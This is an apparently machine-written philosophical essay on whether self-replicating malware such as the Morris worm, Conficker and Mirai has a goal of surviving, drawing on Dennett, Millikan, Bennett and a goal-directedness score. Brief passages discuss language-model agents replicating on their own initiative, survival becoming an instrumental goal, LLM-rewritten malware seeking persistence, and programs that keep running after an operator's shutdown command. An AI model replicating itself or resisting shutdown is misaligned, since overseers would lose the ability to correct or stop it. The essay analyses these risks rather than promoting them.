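# Whether self-replicating malware has a goal of surviving, and what the answer means for AI risk

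## Worms, botnets and what it takes to have a goal

Self-replicating malware is harmful software that copies itself, usually onto computers its author doesn't own. It has a reputation for returning after defenders shut it down. The security company Trend Micro describes a botnet, a network of hijacked machines, whose rebuilding instructions fit in a text file of about five kilobytes. If defenders took down the server controlling the network, the person running it could unpack the file on a newly rented server, and an AI tool would configure and restore everything in a few minutes.

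Saying that such software "wants to survive", as people often do, adds very little to a description of the code in this case. The file is a list of steps, and the network returned after its removal because somebody wanted it back and had prepared for losing it.

The question is harder when no person acts. Suppose a program runs as two processes, each of which checks every minute that the other is still running and restarts it if not. Anyone who has read the code knows that if a technician kills one process, the other will restart it. "It wants to survive" may be shorthand for this behavior, in which case the phrase is harmless but redundant. But it may also mean that the program would find some other way to return if the technician blocked the restart. Nothing in this code gives any reason to expect that, so the claim needs evidence of its own.

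A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without a user's help. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who has studied worms since the early 2000s, describes the classic pattern, in which an exact copy of the code arrives on a new machine and starts running. He contrasts this with a dropper, malware that gets a foothold on a device and then installs other code. A network can therefore grow quickly even if no program in it makes a full copy of itself.

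A botnet is a set of compromised machines that run the same malware and act together, usually for an operator, the person or group that sends the commands. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) lists typical members (Android TV boxes, smart appliances, security cameras) and typical uses, including sending spam, planting more malware and flooding a company with bogus traffic. The same malware can be a worm and also form a botnet, because "worm" refers to how software spreads and "botnet" to how someone controls it.

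Cleaning one machine rarely ends a botnet. According to *Socks5Systemz* (Potter, 2024), the attackers will probably have infected other devices as well, and they can easily replace the channels through which infected machines communicate with their command servers. The botnet lasts because many machines are infected and its operators maintain it. Neither requires any single copy of the malware to do anything to preserve itself, so a botnet's long life does not by itself show that the software is trying to survive.

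Persistence behaviour is any action that keeps a program running or present on machines, whatever produces the action. PC Gamer's *Great, now even malware is using LLMs to rewrite its code* quotes Google on Promptflux, an experimental program that prompts Google's Gemini model to rewrite the program's source code and then saves the new version in the Startup folder, from which a computer launches software when it boots. Google says the purpose is "to establish persistence", but does not specify whether that purpose is the programmer's or the program's. TrendAI's *The Industrialization of Botnets* describes RondoDox, a botnet that infects routers and video recorders, removes rival malware from each device it takes over and then blocks the route it used to get in. Both examples count as persistence behaviour whether or not the programs have goals.

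### Three accounts of having a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett ties having a goal to prediction. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) distinguishes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. The physical stance uses the thing's material make-up and the laws of physics. The design stance ignores the material and assumes that the thing will work as its maker designed it to, which is how almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. The intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent. One works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Survival comes first on Dennett's list of the basic desires that this strategy assigns to people, and citing it normally ends a chain of "why?" questions.

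Dennett holds that any system has beliefs and desires in the fullest sense if this strategy yields many reliable predictions of its behaviour. That sounds far too generous. In his own example, one could say that the lectern in a lecture hall believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and correctly predict every time that it will stay put. Dennett rules the lectern out because we could already predict this without attributing beliefs or desires to it.

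One objection is that this is only a fact about the observer's ignorance, since a good enough physicist could predict even a human being without talking about desires. Dennett's reply is the best argument for his view. He imagines Martians who can calculate every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he places an order for 500 shares. They would still miss a real pattern if they didn't see that countless other movements, by countless other people, would have placed the same order with the same effect on the market. We can describe that pattern only in terms of what people want and believe. Dennett says that anyone is free to adopt the stance or not, but that how well it works if adopted is "perfectly objective".

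A simple worm looks for machines that still accept a factory password, copies itself onto them and adds itself to the list of programs that start with the machine. The design stance already covers all of this. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* makes the same point about hammers and ordinary programs, to which one can apply the intentional stance without learning anything new. But Dennett's standard is comparative. In a passage that *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) quotes, he counts some computers as intentional systems because the stance predicts them "most efficiently". A network administrator who has never seen the worm's code might do quite well by supposing that it is trying to stay. Her ignorance of the code would not settle the question for Dennett, though. He looks for a pattern that many different movements could have fit, and the simple worm shows almost no such pattern.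 If she deletes the startup entry and stops the process, it does nothing else. It belongs with clams and thermostats at the very bottom of his scale, which he does not think has a sharp lower edge.

Another tradition defines a thing's function by why the thing is there. Larry Wright proposed in the 1970s that "the function of X is Z" means that X is there because it does Z, and that Z is a consequence of X's being there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) traces the line from Wright to Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander, for whom a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection kept it. To turn these theories of function into a theory of goals, one has to add that a system aims at an outcome when its parts are there because they brought that outcome about.

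This approach is useful because it can distinguish a function from a lucky side effect, and a broken part from one that never had a function. Noses hold up glasses, but that is not why we have noses. A heart with a hole in it may move too little blood to keep a person alive, but its function is still to pump. Millikan insists in *In Defense of Proper Functions* that some devices cannot do what they are for. A theory based on prediction has trouble with such devices, because the best prediction about a broken device is that it will stay broken.

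The programmer put the startup routine in the worm because it keeps the program present after a reboot. This fits Wright's formula, so the routine has the function of persistence, and that function comes from the designer's goal. Copying complicates this account. The copy on the thousandth machine exists partly because earlier copies lasted long enough to spread, which seems to satisfy Wright's formula without any reference to a programmer. Does the worm then have its own goal of persisting?

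That doesn't follow, because Wright's formula is known to be too loose for this purpose. Christopher Boorse objected to it in 1976 with the example of a hose that leaks gas and knocks out the man who would have mended it. The leak continues because it disables him, yet nobody thinks that is its function. Millikan's and Neander's version is stricter because it requires selection, which needs variants that differ in how many copies they leave. A worm that copies itself exactly has no such variants, so its persistence routine has a function derived from the programmer but no selected function of its own. Researchers have also built programs whose copies do vary, and this argument doesn't apply to them.

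There is also a general reason to doubt that a thing's history determines whether it has a goal. Bennett (1993) points out in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* that people explained what animals do by what they want for centuries before anyone had a theory of evolution. On his view, whether an animal has a goal depends on how it does and would behave across actual and possible environments. Its ancestry may explain how it came to have the goal, but that is a separate question.

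On the third account, a system has a goal only if some internal state represents an outcome and the system uses that state to select actions. Fred Dretske's work on the origins of agency takes this approach. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, connect the search for goals inside AI models with the belief-desire-intention tradition in the philosophy of action, which holds that an agent's reason for acting is an internal state that causes the act. For Dennett, a reason is the best explanation someone could give of the act. The difference matters to a defender because, if an internal state causes the behaviour, altering that state should alter everything that follows from it, whereas a good explanation need not identify any state to alter.

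Dennett also gives the best short argument for this rival view. Suppose an engineer tries to build a device with a separate response for every situation. Adding even ten percent more inputs or actions tends to multiply the device's internal complexity by orders of magnitude, which soon becomes too much for even the largest machines. Brains somehow avoid this problem. Language is the only known system of representation that is both compact and endlessly extensible, so perhaps brains store beliefs and desires in something like sentences. Dennett expects some loose version of this to prove correct, but he denies that it has to be. He accuses its supporters of confusing the pattern in behaviour, which he thinks is beyond doubt, with a matching pattern in the machinery, which is a hypothesis.

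The simple worm fails this test. Its code contains an instruction that writes a startup entry, but nothing in the worm represents still being on the machine tomorrow. The instruction would run the same way on a machine where the entry was useless.

*Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023) takes a fourth position, that only living things have goals of their own, because only they continuously make their own parts. According to the paper, continuing to exist is the primary goal of any organism, while algorithms are and will remain tools of real agents. On that view, neither worms nor AI systems that run as software have goals of their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes less demanding "organisational" accounts, which give a part a function when it helps to maintain a system that in turn maintains the part, as the heart pumps the blood that feeds the heart.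 Similarly, a worm's startup routine keeps the program in place, and the program contains the routine. Only the requirement that the system's organisation be complex excludes the worm, and how complex is left to judgement. Classifying malware in these ways gives a defender little help in predicting what it will do next.

### The thermostat

Philosophers often discuss the thermostat because it is about the simplest device that people are tempted to describe as wanting something. It measures the temperature, compares it with the setting on a dial and switches the boiler on or off.

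In 1943 Norbert Wiener and colleagues would have called a thermostat purposive without hesitation, since they argued that purposive behaviour, in animals or machines, meant only "purpose controlled by feed-back". Dennett is nearly as willing to do so, but he points out that the device's states are about very little. The same control box could regulate the water in a tank if connected to a float and a valve, or the speed of a train if connected to an engine. Nothing in the box itself concerns heat. He then imagines enriching the thermostat step by step. It gains an eye that can recognise shivering people, and enough geography to infer that Winnipeg in December is cold. It chooses the boiler fuel, buys from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. Each addition makes it harder to move the device to another job without rebuilding it, until one may as well say that it has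 beliefs about heat and about the room it is in. Dennett finds no single point at which representation begins.

Bennett, who counts himself in Dennett's camp, thinks the thermostat should not count as wanting anything. He proposes a "unity condition": talk of wants is legitimate only when it unites episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. A sea creature might wave its tentacles and bring them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. That trigger fully explains the movement, so saying that the creature wants food adds nothing. Another animal might get food in many different ways, prompted by different senses in different surroundings. Its movements share only a tendency to end in a meal, so saying that it wants food lets an observer predict that it will go after a rabbit somehow, which no list of triggers would allow. Bennett also allows for mistakes. An animal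 that snaps at a fly-sized piece of bark still counts as being after flies, because its surroundings were relevantly like ones in which the snap would have caught a fly.

The "somehow" is the useful word. The thermostat switches the boiler, and if the wire to the boiler is loose it goes on switching.

The table compares how the accounts apply to some devices, including two worms. The thermostat with a stuck output is a variant of the broken thermostat in the frame-dependence argument below.

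| Device | Does goal talk improve prediction? | Function, by history | Is an objective represented and consulted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary thermostat | Barely | To hold the temperature | A dial setting, compared with a reading |
| Thermostat with a stuck output | No | The same, and it fails to perform it | No, since the setting has no effect |
| Dennett's enriched thermostat | Yes | The same | Very likely, given the range of actions it must coordinate |
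| Worm with a startup entry | No | To keep the program present, for the programmer | No |
| Worm whose two processes restart each other | Barely | The same | A check on whether the other process is running |

The worm in the last row works like the thermostat, except that it regulates its own presence. None of the three accounts treats that difference as further evidence of a goal. On each of them, a device that keeps two processes running is as good or as poor a candidate for having a goal as one that holds a room at 20 degrees. People are tempted to say the worm has a will to live almost entirely because it protects itself, as living things do. But this similarity in what they regulate doesn't show that they regulate it in the same way.

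### Is there a fact of the matter?

Two papers from 2025 argue that it is a mistake to look for a right answer. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, start from a common definition of an agent as something that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that judging whether a system meets any of these conditions requires first making a choice that the system itself does not determine. They call these choices, taken together, a reference frame.

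Malware illustrates the boundary problem well, because the candidate agent could be one copy on one router, the whole botnet, or the botnet together with its operator. In Trend Micro's case, the software is inert without its owner, but the two together adapt, plan and recover from losses. The source of an action likewise depends on which causes one includes in the model. Abel and colleagues observe that every system with outputs fits some goal or other. A rock rolling downhill, for example, might have the goal of rolling downhill. Similarly, in inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers what an agent values from what it does, a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour. An observer needs some extra principle, such as a preference for simple explanations, to rule out trivial answers. Adaptation also depends on the definition used, since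 a fixed rule that maps inputs to outputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.

Most of this seems right, and less damaging than it sounds. The paper offers a philosophical argument and leaves the formal proof to later work. It calls the choice of frame arbitrary but leaves open how one should choose, and it mentions predictive or explanatory power as a possible principle, which is roughly where Dennett began. A quantity that depends on a frame, such as velocity, can be definite once someone has fixed the frame. The question of whether malware adapts therefore needs a stated boundary before anyone tries to answer it.

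Rajcic and Søgaard go further and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Their criticism covers a numerical measure of how well the hypothesis of a goal predicts behaviour, but their wider objection applies to any method that infers goals from behaviour. A mouse that runs through a maze to some cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger. It might also settle for claiming the cheese now and eating it later. Its run through the maze is consistent with all of these. Similarly, a worm's resistance to removal is consistent with a goal of existing, of keeping hold of this machine, or of remaining available to the operator.

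They argue that looking inside a system does not solve the problem, because different systems can pursue the same goal through different mechanisms, and because a goal may lie partly outside the system. A mouse that has learned to look for something yellow may be after cheese without representing cheese. In an experiment, they trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks, and then trained a second classifier to identify a network's task from its raw weights. The second classifier did no better than chance, whether it was linear or not.

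That experiment is weak support for such a broad conclusion, and the point about the cheese is stronger. The experiment used synthetic tasks and tiny networks, and the paper acknowledges that the classifier may be at fault. Failing to read a goal from raw weights with one method doesn't show that other methods would fail, especially methods that observe the network as it runs. The result also has no bearing on a hand-written worm, because an analyst can read the worm's code.

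The main reply is that the accounts lead to different expectations once circumstances change, and everyone can see which expectation comes true, whichever account they prefer. For example, defenders might find how a piece of malware survives a reboot and block that route on every machine.

When defenders remove malware and block the route it used to return, what happens next depends on what made it persist. If it only followed a fixed routine, it stays gone. If the program has an objective and can search for ways to reach it, it may try a route that nobody programmed, perhaps within minutes. If the copies vary and compete, nearly all of them disappear, and the few that happen not to depend on the blocked route multiply, so the population changes even though no single copy does anything new. If a human operator was behind the persistence, there is a pause while someone works on a new version.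 Bailey's remarks to Engadget about Mirai, the botnet of household devices behind a large internet outage in 2016, fit this last pattern. Mirai ran on many kinds of device, but someone had to at least recompile the code for each new chip architecture.

The same method partly answers the worry about cheese. Bennett considers a monkey whose cry sends its companions up a tree, and asks whether it wants them to believe that a leopard is near or only to climb. He suggests looking for occasions when the right response to a leopard is something other than climbing, and seeing whether the monkey still cries. For malware, an obvious test is a shutdown command from the operator. A program that aims to serve the operator would stop, while one that aims to go on existing would keep running if it could. There will always be finer distinctions, and some questions about them will have no answer. Dennett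 and Bennett both accept that, and defenders can too, since they rarely need to know whether a worm's goal concerns this router or routers in general.

This reply shows that the differences that matter are differences in behaviour under changed conditions, but it does not refute either paper. It does not show that the word "goal" names one of those differences. Trials also cannot cover every condition, so a program that failed to improvise in ten tests might still improvise in the eleventh. Rajcic and Søgaard would probably object to little of the reply. They grant that measures of goal-directedness can have practical value, and they propose putting systems into realistic simulations, varying the constraints and observing what persists.

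### Four questions for comparing cases

The three accounts pick out different properties, so the following questions ask about each property separately to help compare cases of self-replicating software. They are not an established or validated test, and the answers do not add up to a score.

1. Is survival represented anywhere in the system?
2. Do the means change when they fail?
3. Where does the aim come from?
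4. How is survival traded against other aims?

Finding out whether a system represents its own survival requires looking inside it, and the difficulty depends on what the system consists of. An analyst can read the code of a hand-written worm. For a program that works through a language model, the first places to look are its plain-text instructions and written plans, though a sentence about survival in a plan is weak evidence unless removing it changes what the program does. Representation also comes in degrees. A program that only checks whether a process is running represents much less about survival than one that describes the threat and what would follow from deletion.

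We can test for Bennett's "somehow" by blocking a system's usual route to an outcome and watching whether it changes its means. A long list of fallback routines, each written in advance, can look like flexibility until a defender has blocked them all. The tester also has to specify whether the system is the botnet together with its operator or the software on one device, because a botnet with a competent operator will nearly always change its means, while the software on any one device never does.

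The aim could come from a programmer, selection among copies, the training of an AI model, or an instruction someone typed. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguishes worms that people deliberately release from AI agents that replicate on their own initiative, and says that current systems may not yet have persistent motivations to replicate. It adds that such motivations might appear because an agent trained on long tasks does better the longer it survives and the more resources it controls. Survival could then become an instrumental goal, meaning one pursued as a means of completing the task. The two kinds of replication could look identical on the network, but they need different remedies. Arresting the person who released a worm stops them from writing its next version, but there may be nobody to arrest when an agent replicates on its own initiative.

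The trade-off between survival and other aims is the hardest of these to observe, because it shows only when they conflict. Dennett's rules for assigning desires allow both for survival as a basic want, which needs no further reason, and for wants that serve other ends, and only such a conflict can tell them apart. A program that goes quiet to avoid detection spreads more slowly so that it can stay longer. One that copies itself so fast that the host machine crashes puts speed ahead of survival, and one that finishes its task and then deletes itself puts the task first. With a simple worm, though, these priorities are the programmer's. The programmer set them while writing the code, perhaps without thinking about them, and the worm has no way to reweigh them.

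## The Morris worm, Conficker and Mirai: survival rules written by programmers

Programmers have written survival rules into worms since at least 1988. These worms are the easiest cases to judge because analysts can read or reconstruct the code. Sometimes analysts also know what the programmer wanted a rule to do and can compare that with what it did on real networks, which was often different.

### The Morris worm

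Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, released a worm onto the Internet on 2 November 1988. The network then had about 60,000 computers, according to *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989). The worm could run on only two families of machine, but it eventually reached thousands of computers. Spafford (1988), in *The Internet Worm Program*, worked from three reconstructions of the code and found nothing that destroyed files or sent stolen information anywhere. The damage came from copies accumulating on each machine until it slowed down or, in some cases, stopped working.

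According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit judgment that upheld Morris's conviction, he wanted the worm to spread widely without drawing attention. He knew that several copies on one computer would slow it down and give the worm away, so he made new copies check whether another was already there.

A new copy tried to connect to a port (a numbered channel for network traffic) on the machine it had just infected, where an earlier copy would be listening. If something answered, the two programs exchanged numbers to confirm that both were copies of the worm, and then each sent the other a random number. If the total was even, the new copy would quit, and if it was odd, the earlier one would. The copy that was due to quit didn't do so until it had tried more than ten words from a built-in list of 432 likely passwords, and it kept attacking other machines in the meantime.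 Spafford gives this delay as part of the reason so many machines had several copies.

A defender could have used the check against the worm by running a harmless program that listened on the same port and answered as a copy would. New copies would then have shut themselves down. According to the court, Morris worried about this and programmed the worm to duplicate itself every seventh time it received a "yes". Spafford's account differs slightly and is probably more accurate, since he took it from the code. In his account, each new copy had a one-in-seven random chance of skipping the check altogether. He calls these copies "immortal" because they never again took part in reducing the number of worms on their machine. Any error during the check had the same effect.

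Suppose that 70 copies arrive on a machine between one restart and the next. On average, ten skip the check and stay. The other 60 run it, and the exchanges eventually eliminate all but about one. The number of immortal copies, those that skip the check, will usually be between seven and thirteen, and the chance of there being none is only about one in 50,000. The average rises with the number of arrivals, without limit. Seven arrivals leave one immortal copy on average and 700 leave a hundred, because an immortal copy takes no part in the check and so doesn't turn later arrivals away. If every copy had run the check, about one would have remained, however many arrived.

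Morris relied on restarts to keep the number of copies down. Shutting down a computer killed every copy on it, and according to the court, computers were typically shut down every week or two. Letting one copy in seven through would have done little harm if only a handful had arrived between restarts, but Morris badly underestimated how many would. The worm made this worse because a copy that had run for 12 hours erased its list of the machines it had marked as infected or immune, and could then attack them again.

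The exemption was meant to protect the worm against decoys, but on the first evening nobody had one ready because nobody had heard of the worm. With a perfect decoy on the machine, 70 arrivals would have left about ten copies. Without one, they left about ten, plus the winner of the exchanges. The exemption applied whether or not a decoy was present, so that evening it brought no benefit, and the resulting overload revealed the worm to administrators. Less than 12 hours after the worm's discovery, programmers at Berkeley had published interim measures to stop its spread.

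Morris also tried to stop the worm once he realised what was happening. He and a friend at Harvard sent out an anonymous message explaining how to kill it, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. The worm kept spreading after he wanted it gone. Its behaviour reflected what he had wanted when he finished the code, and he had left himself no way to change it.

### Conficker

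The programmers who wrote Conficker, a worm that first appeared in November 2008, had a way to change it. Conficker spread through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had only just patched. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that a third of all machines still lacked the patch in January 2009.

Every day, each infected machine calculated a list of 250 new domain names (the addresses people type to reach websites) and tried to connect to them for instructions and new code. The operators knew which names would come up, so they could regain contact by registering just one, while defenders had to block all 250 each day. A fixed server address would have given defenders a single target to seize.

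Microsoft, domain registries, antivirus companies and academics formed the Conficker Working Group, which used the worm's own method to predict the domain names it would generate and, for the most part, managed to register or block them in advance. That came to more than 91,000 names a year. The group twice made small errors in March 2009, and Conficker's programmers used them to install a new version, Conficker C, on part of the botnet. The new version generated 50,000 names a day, or more than 18 million a year. It also added peer-to-peer updating, in which infected machines pass new code directly to one another without a central server. Analysts at SRI International, a research institute, noted that someone had already used this network to distribute malicious code, and that defenders had no way to hinder it comparable to blocking domain names.

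When defenders closed one route, Conficker's programmers found another and the botnet came back. Its return resembles Bennett's "somehow" only from a distance. *An Analysis of Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points* (Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran, 2009) calls Conficker a "self-updating" worm, but it updated itself only in the sense that it fetched and installed whatever its programmers had written. *A Foray into Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points*, by the same researchers, describes the worm's first two versions as the start of a chain of revisions aimed at resisting eradication.

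Conficker's programmers failed to reach some infected machines, which kept the older versions with the shorter list of names. Asghari and colleagues' records contain all three versions. If the software itself had been searching for a way around the blockade, we would expect the older copies to have changed too, but they stayed as they were.

Conficker also disabled Windows updates, several Windows security services and popular antivirus products, and it blocked access to well-known security websites. Most of the usual remedies reach a computer through one of these channels, so a user who took no unusual steps would probably keep the infection. These measures blocked remedies that its programmers could list in advance.

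In April 2009 the operators used Conficker C to install a program that sold fake antivirus software for $50 to $100, and close to a million people paid. The operators then went silent for months. A year later Mikko Hypponen, chief research officer at the security company F-Secure, called Conficker a "headless botnet" (Prince 2010, *Conficker*). In 2011 the FBI and police in several other countries arrested people connected with the scheme.

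The infections long outlasted the operators' interest in them. Defenders had pointed many of the domain names at their own servers, a technique called sinkholing, so that infected machines connected to those servers and left a record. Asghari and colleagues analysed the records from February 2009 to September 2014. The records contain 223 million distinct addresses for 2009 and 120 million for 2013, far more than the number of infected machines, because internet providers keep assigning new addresses to the same machine. After accounting for this, they estimated that nearly a million machines still had Conficker about six years after it appeared.

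That count is now twelve years old. *We Wrote an Academic Paper on Conficker in 2026* (2026), a blog post by an industrial security specialist, gives no worldwide figure but describes sites where investigators commonly find 10 to 70 separate worms, with infections more than a decade old. The computers are too old to run modern security software, and the plants depend on them too heavily to take them out of service soon.

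Conficker lasted so long mostly because owners neglected their machines. Asghari and colleagues compared 62 countries and found that people seemed to clean up infected machines even more slowly than they replaced computers running Windows XP. National centres set up to help infected users had no visible effect. Levels of IT development and unlicensed software use explained much of the difference between countries. Trend Micro researchers quoted by CyberScoop also link the worm's persistence to old systems that no longer receive patches. The worm's blocking of updates surely helped it last, but it did this on every machine, so the blocking can't explain why some countries cleaned up faster than others.

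Malware that doesn't copy itself can last in the same way. According to Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre, the operators of the BADBOX 2.0 botnet compromise many devices before anyone buys them. The German government seized the botnet's command servers in December 2024. Since March 2025, Shadowserver, a security organisation, has redirected traffic from nearly 3 million of the devices to its own servers. The devices keep trying to connect, although their traffic no longer reaches the criminals.

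Conficker's daily calls also ended up making it easier to remove. While its operators were active, the calls brought updates that helped the program last. Once defenders controlled the domain names, each call gave them the network address of an infected machine, which an internet provider needs to find the owner and offer help. The program kept calling anyway. A program that represented its own survival, and could work out what the calls now led to, would have had a good reason to stop.

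### Mirai

Mirai, the botnet of household devices behind several large attacks in late 2016, did not even have a startup entry. Antonakakis, April and colleagues followed it for seven months in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*. An infected device scanned the Internet, more or less at random, for other devices that accepted remote logins. It tried ten username and password pairs, from a fixed list of 62, on each one it found. If a pair worked, the infected device reported this to a server, and a separate program logged in and installed the malware. Strictly speaking, no copy of Mirai copied itself, and Antonakakis and colleagues call it "worm-like". The replicator was the infected devices together with the operator's servers.

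Once installed, Mirai deleted its own file from the device and gave its running process a random name. This made it harder to find, but with the file gone, a restart removed it. Its programmers had given up persistence on the device for concealment.

Losing a copy mattered very little. Pen Test Partners, a security company, warned that restarting a device would remove the original Mirai, but that the botnet would find and reinfect the device within a few minutes unless the owner closed the security hole. A device that restarts once a month and is reinfected five minutes later is clean for about 0.01 percent of the time. To its owner, the infection is almost continuous, even though each restart destroys one copy and a new one replaces it.

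Mirai also terminated other programs that were using the channels for remote login, along with competing malware, including other versions of Mirai. This protected a copy's control of the device until the next restart, after which whichever botnet reached the device first could infect it.

Antonakakis and colleagues estimate that Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours, levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000, and later peaked at about 600,000. The total can stay level even if no individual copy lasts, as long as new infections keep pace with restarts.

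The botnet as a whole doesn't seem to have had a goal of keeping up its numbers either, because there is no sign that anything in the software monitored them. As far as the published description shows, a Mirai device scanned for victims in the same way whether the botnet was tiny or enormous. The total probably levelled off because there were only so many vulnerable devices to find, while restarts kept removing copies from some of them. A population can be stable without anything regulating it, much as the number of people in a railway station can stay roughly constant all afternoon.

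### A score for goal-directedness

The discussion so far has relied on judgement about what a rule shows. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a numerical measure based on Dennett's view, called maximum entropy goal-directedness. It measures how much better one can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a particular outcome than by assuming that it acts at random.

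To use the measure, one first chooses an outcome and assigns it a utility, for example 1 if the program is still on the machine tomorrow and 0 if it isn't. One then builds a family of imaginary agents that pursue this outcome with varying competence. An agent in the family chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). When β is zero, the agent picks at random, and as β grows, it picks the best action more and more reliably. The formula has this shape because, for any given level of success, it describes the most random behaviour that achieves that level, and so it assumes as little as possible about how the agent works. For a single decision among *n* actions, the score is

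$$\text{MEG} = \max_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_{\beta}(d \mid s) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right]$$

Here *s* is the situation, *d* is the action that the real system takes in it, and π<sub>β</sub>(*d* | *s*) is the probability that the imaginary agent takes that action. The average runs over the situations the system meets and the actions it takes in them. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The lowest score is zero, for a system that acts at random, and the highest is log *n*. In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse can go left or right, and the cheese is equally likely to be on either side. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does so scores 0.69, or log 2.

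Suppose a script has four possible actions, A, B, C and D, and only A keeps it on the machine. The script always takes A. The best-fitting imaginary agent has an extremely high β, so it also takes A practically every time. The logarithm of its prediction is therefore 0, compared with log ¼ = −1.39 for random choice, and the script gets the maximum score of log 4, or about 1.39.

Suppose next that the script runs on two equally common kinds of machine, which a program running on them can tell apart. A is the useful action on the first kind. On the second, the defenders have blocked A, and the useful action is B. The script still always takes A. Let *p* be the probability that an imaginary agent gives to the useful action, with the rest divided equally among the other three. On the first kind of machine, the agent predicts the script's action with probability *p*. On the second kind, A is one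 of the three useless actions, so the agent gives it only (1 − *p*)/3. The average logarithm is ½ log *p* + ½ log((1 − *p*)/3), which is highest when *p* = ½. This gives ½ log ½ + ½ log ⅙ = −1.24, and subtracting −1.39 leaves a score of about 0.14, which is about nine-tenths lower than before even though the script is the same.

The table gives this result along with some variations, all worked out from the same definition.

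| What the program does | What keeps it on the machine | Score in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | Only A | 1.39 |
| Always A | A on nine machines in ten, B on the tenth | 0.95 |
| Always A | A on half the machines, B on the other half | 0.14 |
| A or B, whichever works | A on half the machines, B on the other half | 1.39 |
| Always A | A, B or C, equally well | 0.29 |
| Always A | Any of the four | 0 |

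The last two rows matter for Conficker. When survival is easy, surviving is poor evidence of a goal, because a program that acted at random would survive too. MacDermott and colleagues found the same pattern when a simulated agent had to cross a small grid to a goal without falling off a cliff. As they enlarged the goal area from one square to four, the score of even the best strategies fell. On an old factory computer that receives no updates and that nobody will switch off, almost anything Conficker did would leave it in place. Its survival on such machines is therefore among the weakest evidence that it had a goal of surviving. Better evidence would come from machines whose owners tried to remove it.

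Oddly, the measure can score consistent failure higher than partial success. A script that always took the same useless action on the first kind of machine would score 0.29, twice as much as the script that succeeds half the time. This happens because the family of imaginary agents includes ones with a negative β, which try to avoid the outcome. MacDermott and colleagues accept this result, arguing that consistent failure is no more likely to be an accident than consistent success, and suggest adding a minus sign for those who object.

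A more serious difficulty is that a high score for survival cannot show whether survival is the final aim or an instrumental goal. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's choices affect a target only through an intermediate condition, the system scores at least as high for pursuing the condition as for pursuing the target. A bot can take part in an attack only while it is on the device. If its choices affect the attack only through whether it stays there, it will score at least as high for staying as for attacking, even if staying is useful only as a means.

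Rajcic and Søgaard criticise this numerical measure, and MacDermott and colleagues concede part of their case. The score depends on the chosen outcome and on the mix of situations, as the table shows. Any program that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for the "goal" of performing exactly the actions it performs. A low score may mean only that the investigator chose the wrong outcome. Investigators also cannot calculate the score from a log of past behaviour, because they have to try other strategies in the same environment. Anyone who reports such a score for a piece of malware should therefore also report which defences the test included. The score is then useful, since the fall from 1.39 to 0.14 measures an effect that is easy to miss when a worm is observed only on undefended machines.

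### The four questions

The answers for the three programs are similar, although the details differ.

| | Morris worm | Conficker | Mirai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is survival represented? | Barely: a check for other copies and a marker for quitting | No: only a list of services and websites to block | No: only a way of recognising rivals |
| Do the means change when they fail? | Only among break-in methods written in advance | Only among channels written in advance, unless the authors send new code | Only among passwords written in advance, unless someone revises the code |
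| Where does the aim come from? | Morris | Its authors | Its author, then others who adapted the published code |
| How is survival traded against other aims? | One copy in seven puts staying ahead of concealment | Contact with the operators comes ahead of concealment | Concealment comes ahead of surviving a restart |

The Morris worm comes closest to representing survival, because each copy had a marker that recorded whether it was due to quit. But a copy that lost the exchange with another copy set its marker and later shut itself down. We would not expect this if individual copies had been aiming to survive. The rule makes sense only as part of Morris's plan for the worm as a whole.

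On the second question, the Morris worm tried three ways of breaking into a machine in a fixed order and stopped when one worked, which could look flexible. But once an administrator had blocked all three and the worm's use of guessed passwords, it had no other way in.

The origin of the aim is least clear for Mirai. After somebody published its source code in September 2016, competing operators produced dozens of variants. Antonakakis and colleagues analysed more than 1,000 samples and found 48 different lists of usernames and passwords. Some variants were better at avoiding detection, and others could infect new types of device. The variants differed and competed for the same devices, which is most of what a selected function requires. But the study does not show that particular features became common because they left more copies. People wrote the changes on purpose, and their goals are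 enough to explain what the study found.

The Morris worm had no way to change its rate from one in seven to one in seventy when machines began to fail, though that would have served Morris's purposes far better.

### Is a reliable rule already a goal?

One could accept all of this and still find the standard for having a goal too strict. Conficker stayed on nearly a million machines for about six years, and a rule that secures the same result that often arguably does everything a goal would do. People also have fixed reactions, such as blinking without deliberation when something comes towards their eyes, and nobody doubts that blinking is for protecting the eyes. If the rule never fails in practice, it seems unfair to judge the program by what it would do in a situation that never comes up. Wiener's definition of purpose, which covered any behaviour controlled by feedback, would include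 at least the rules that check a result and respond to it.

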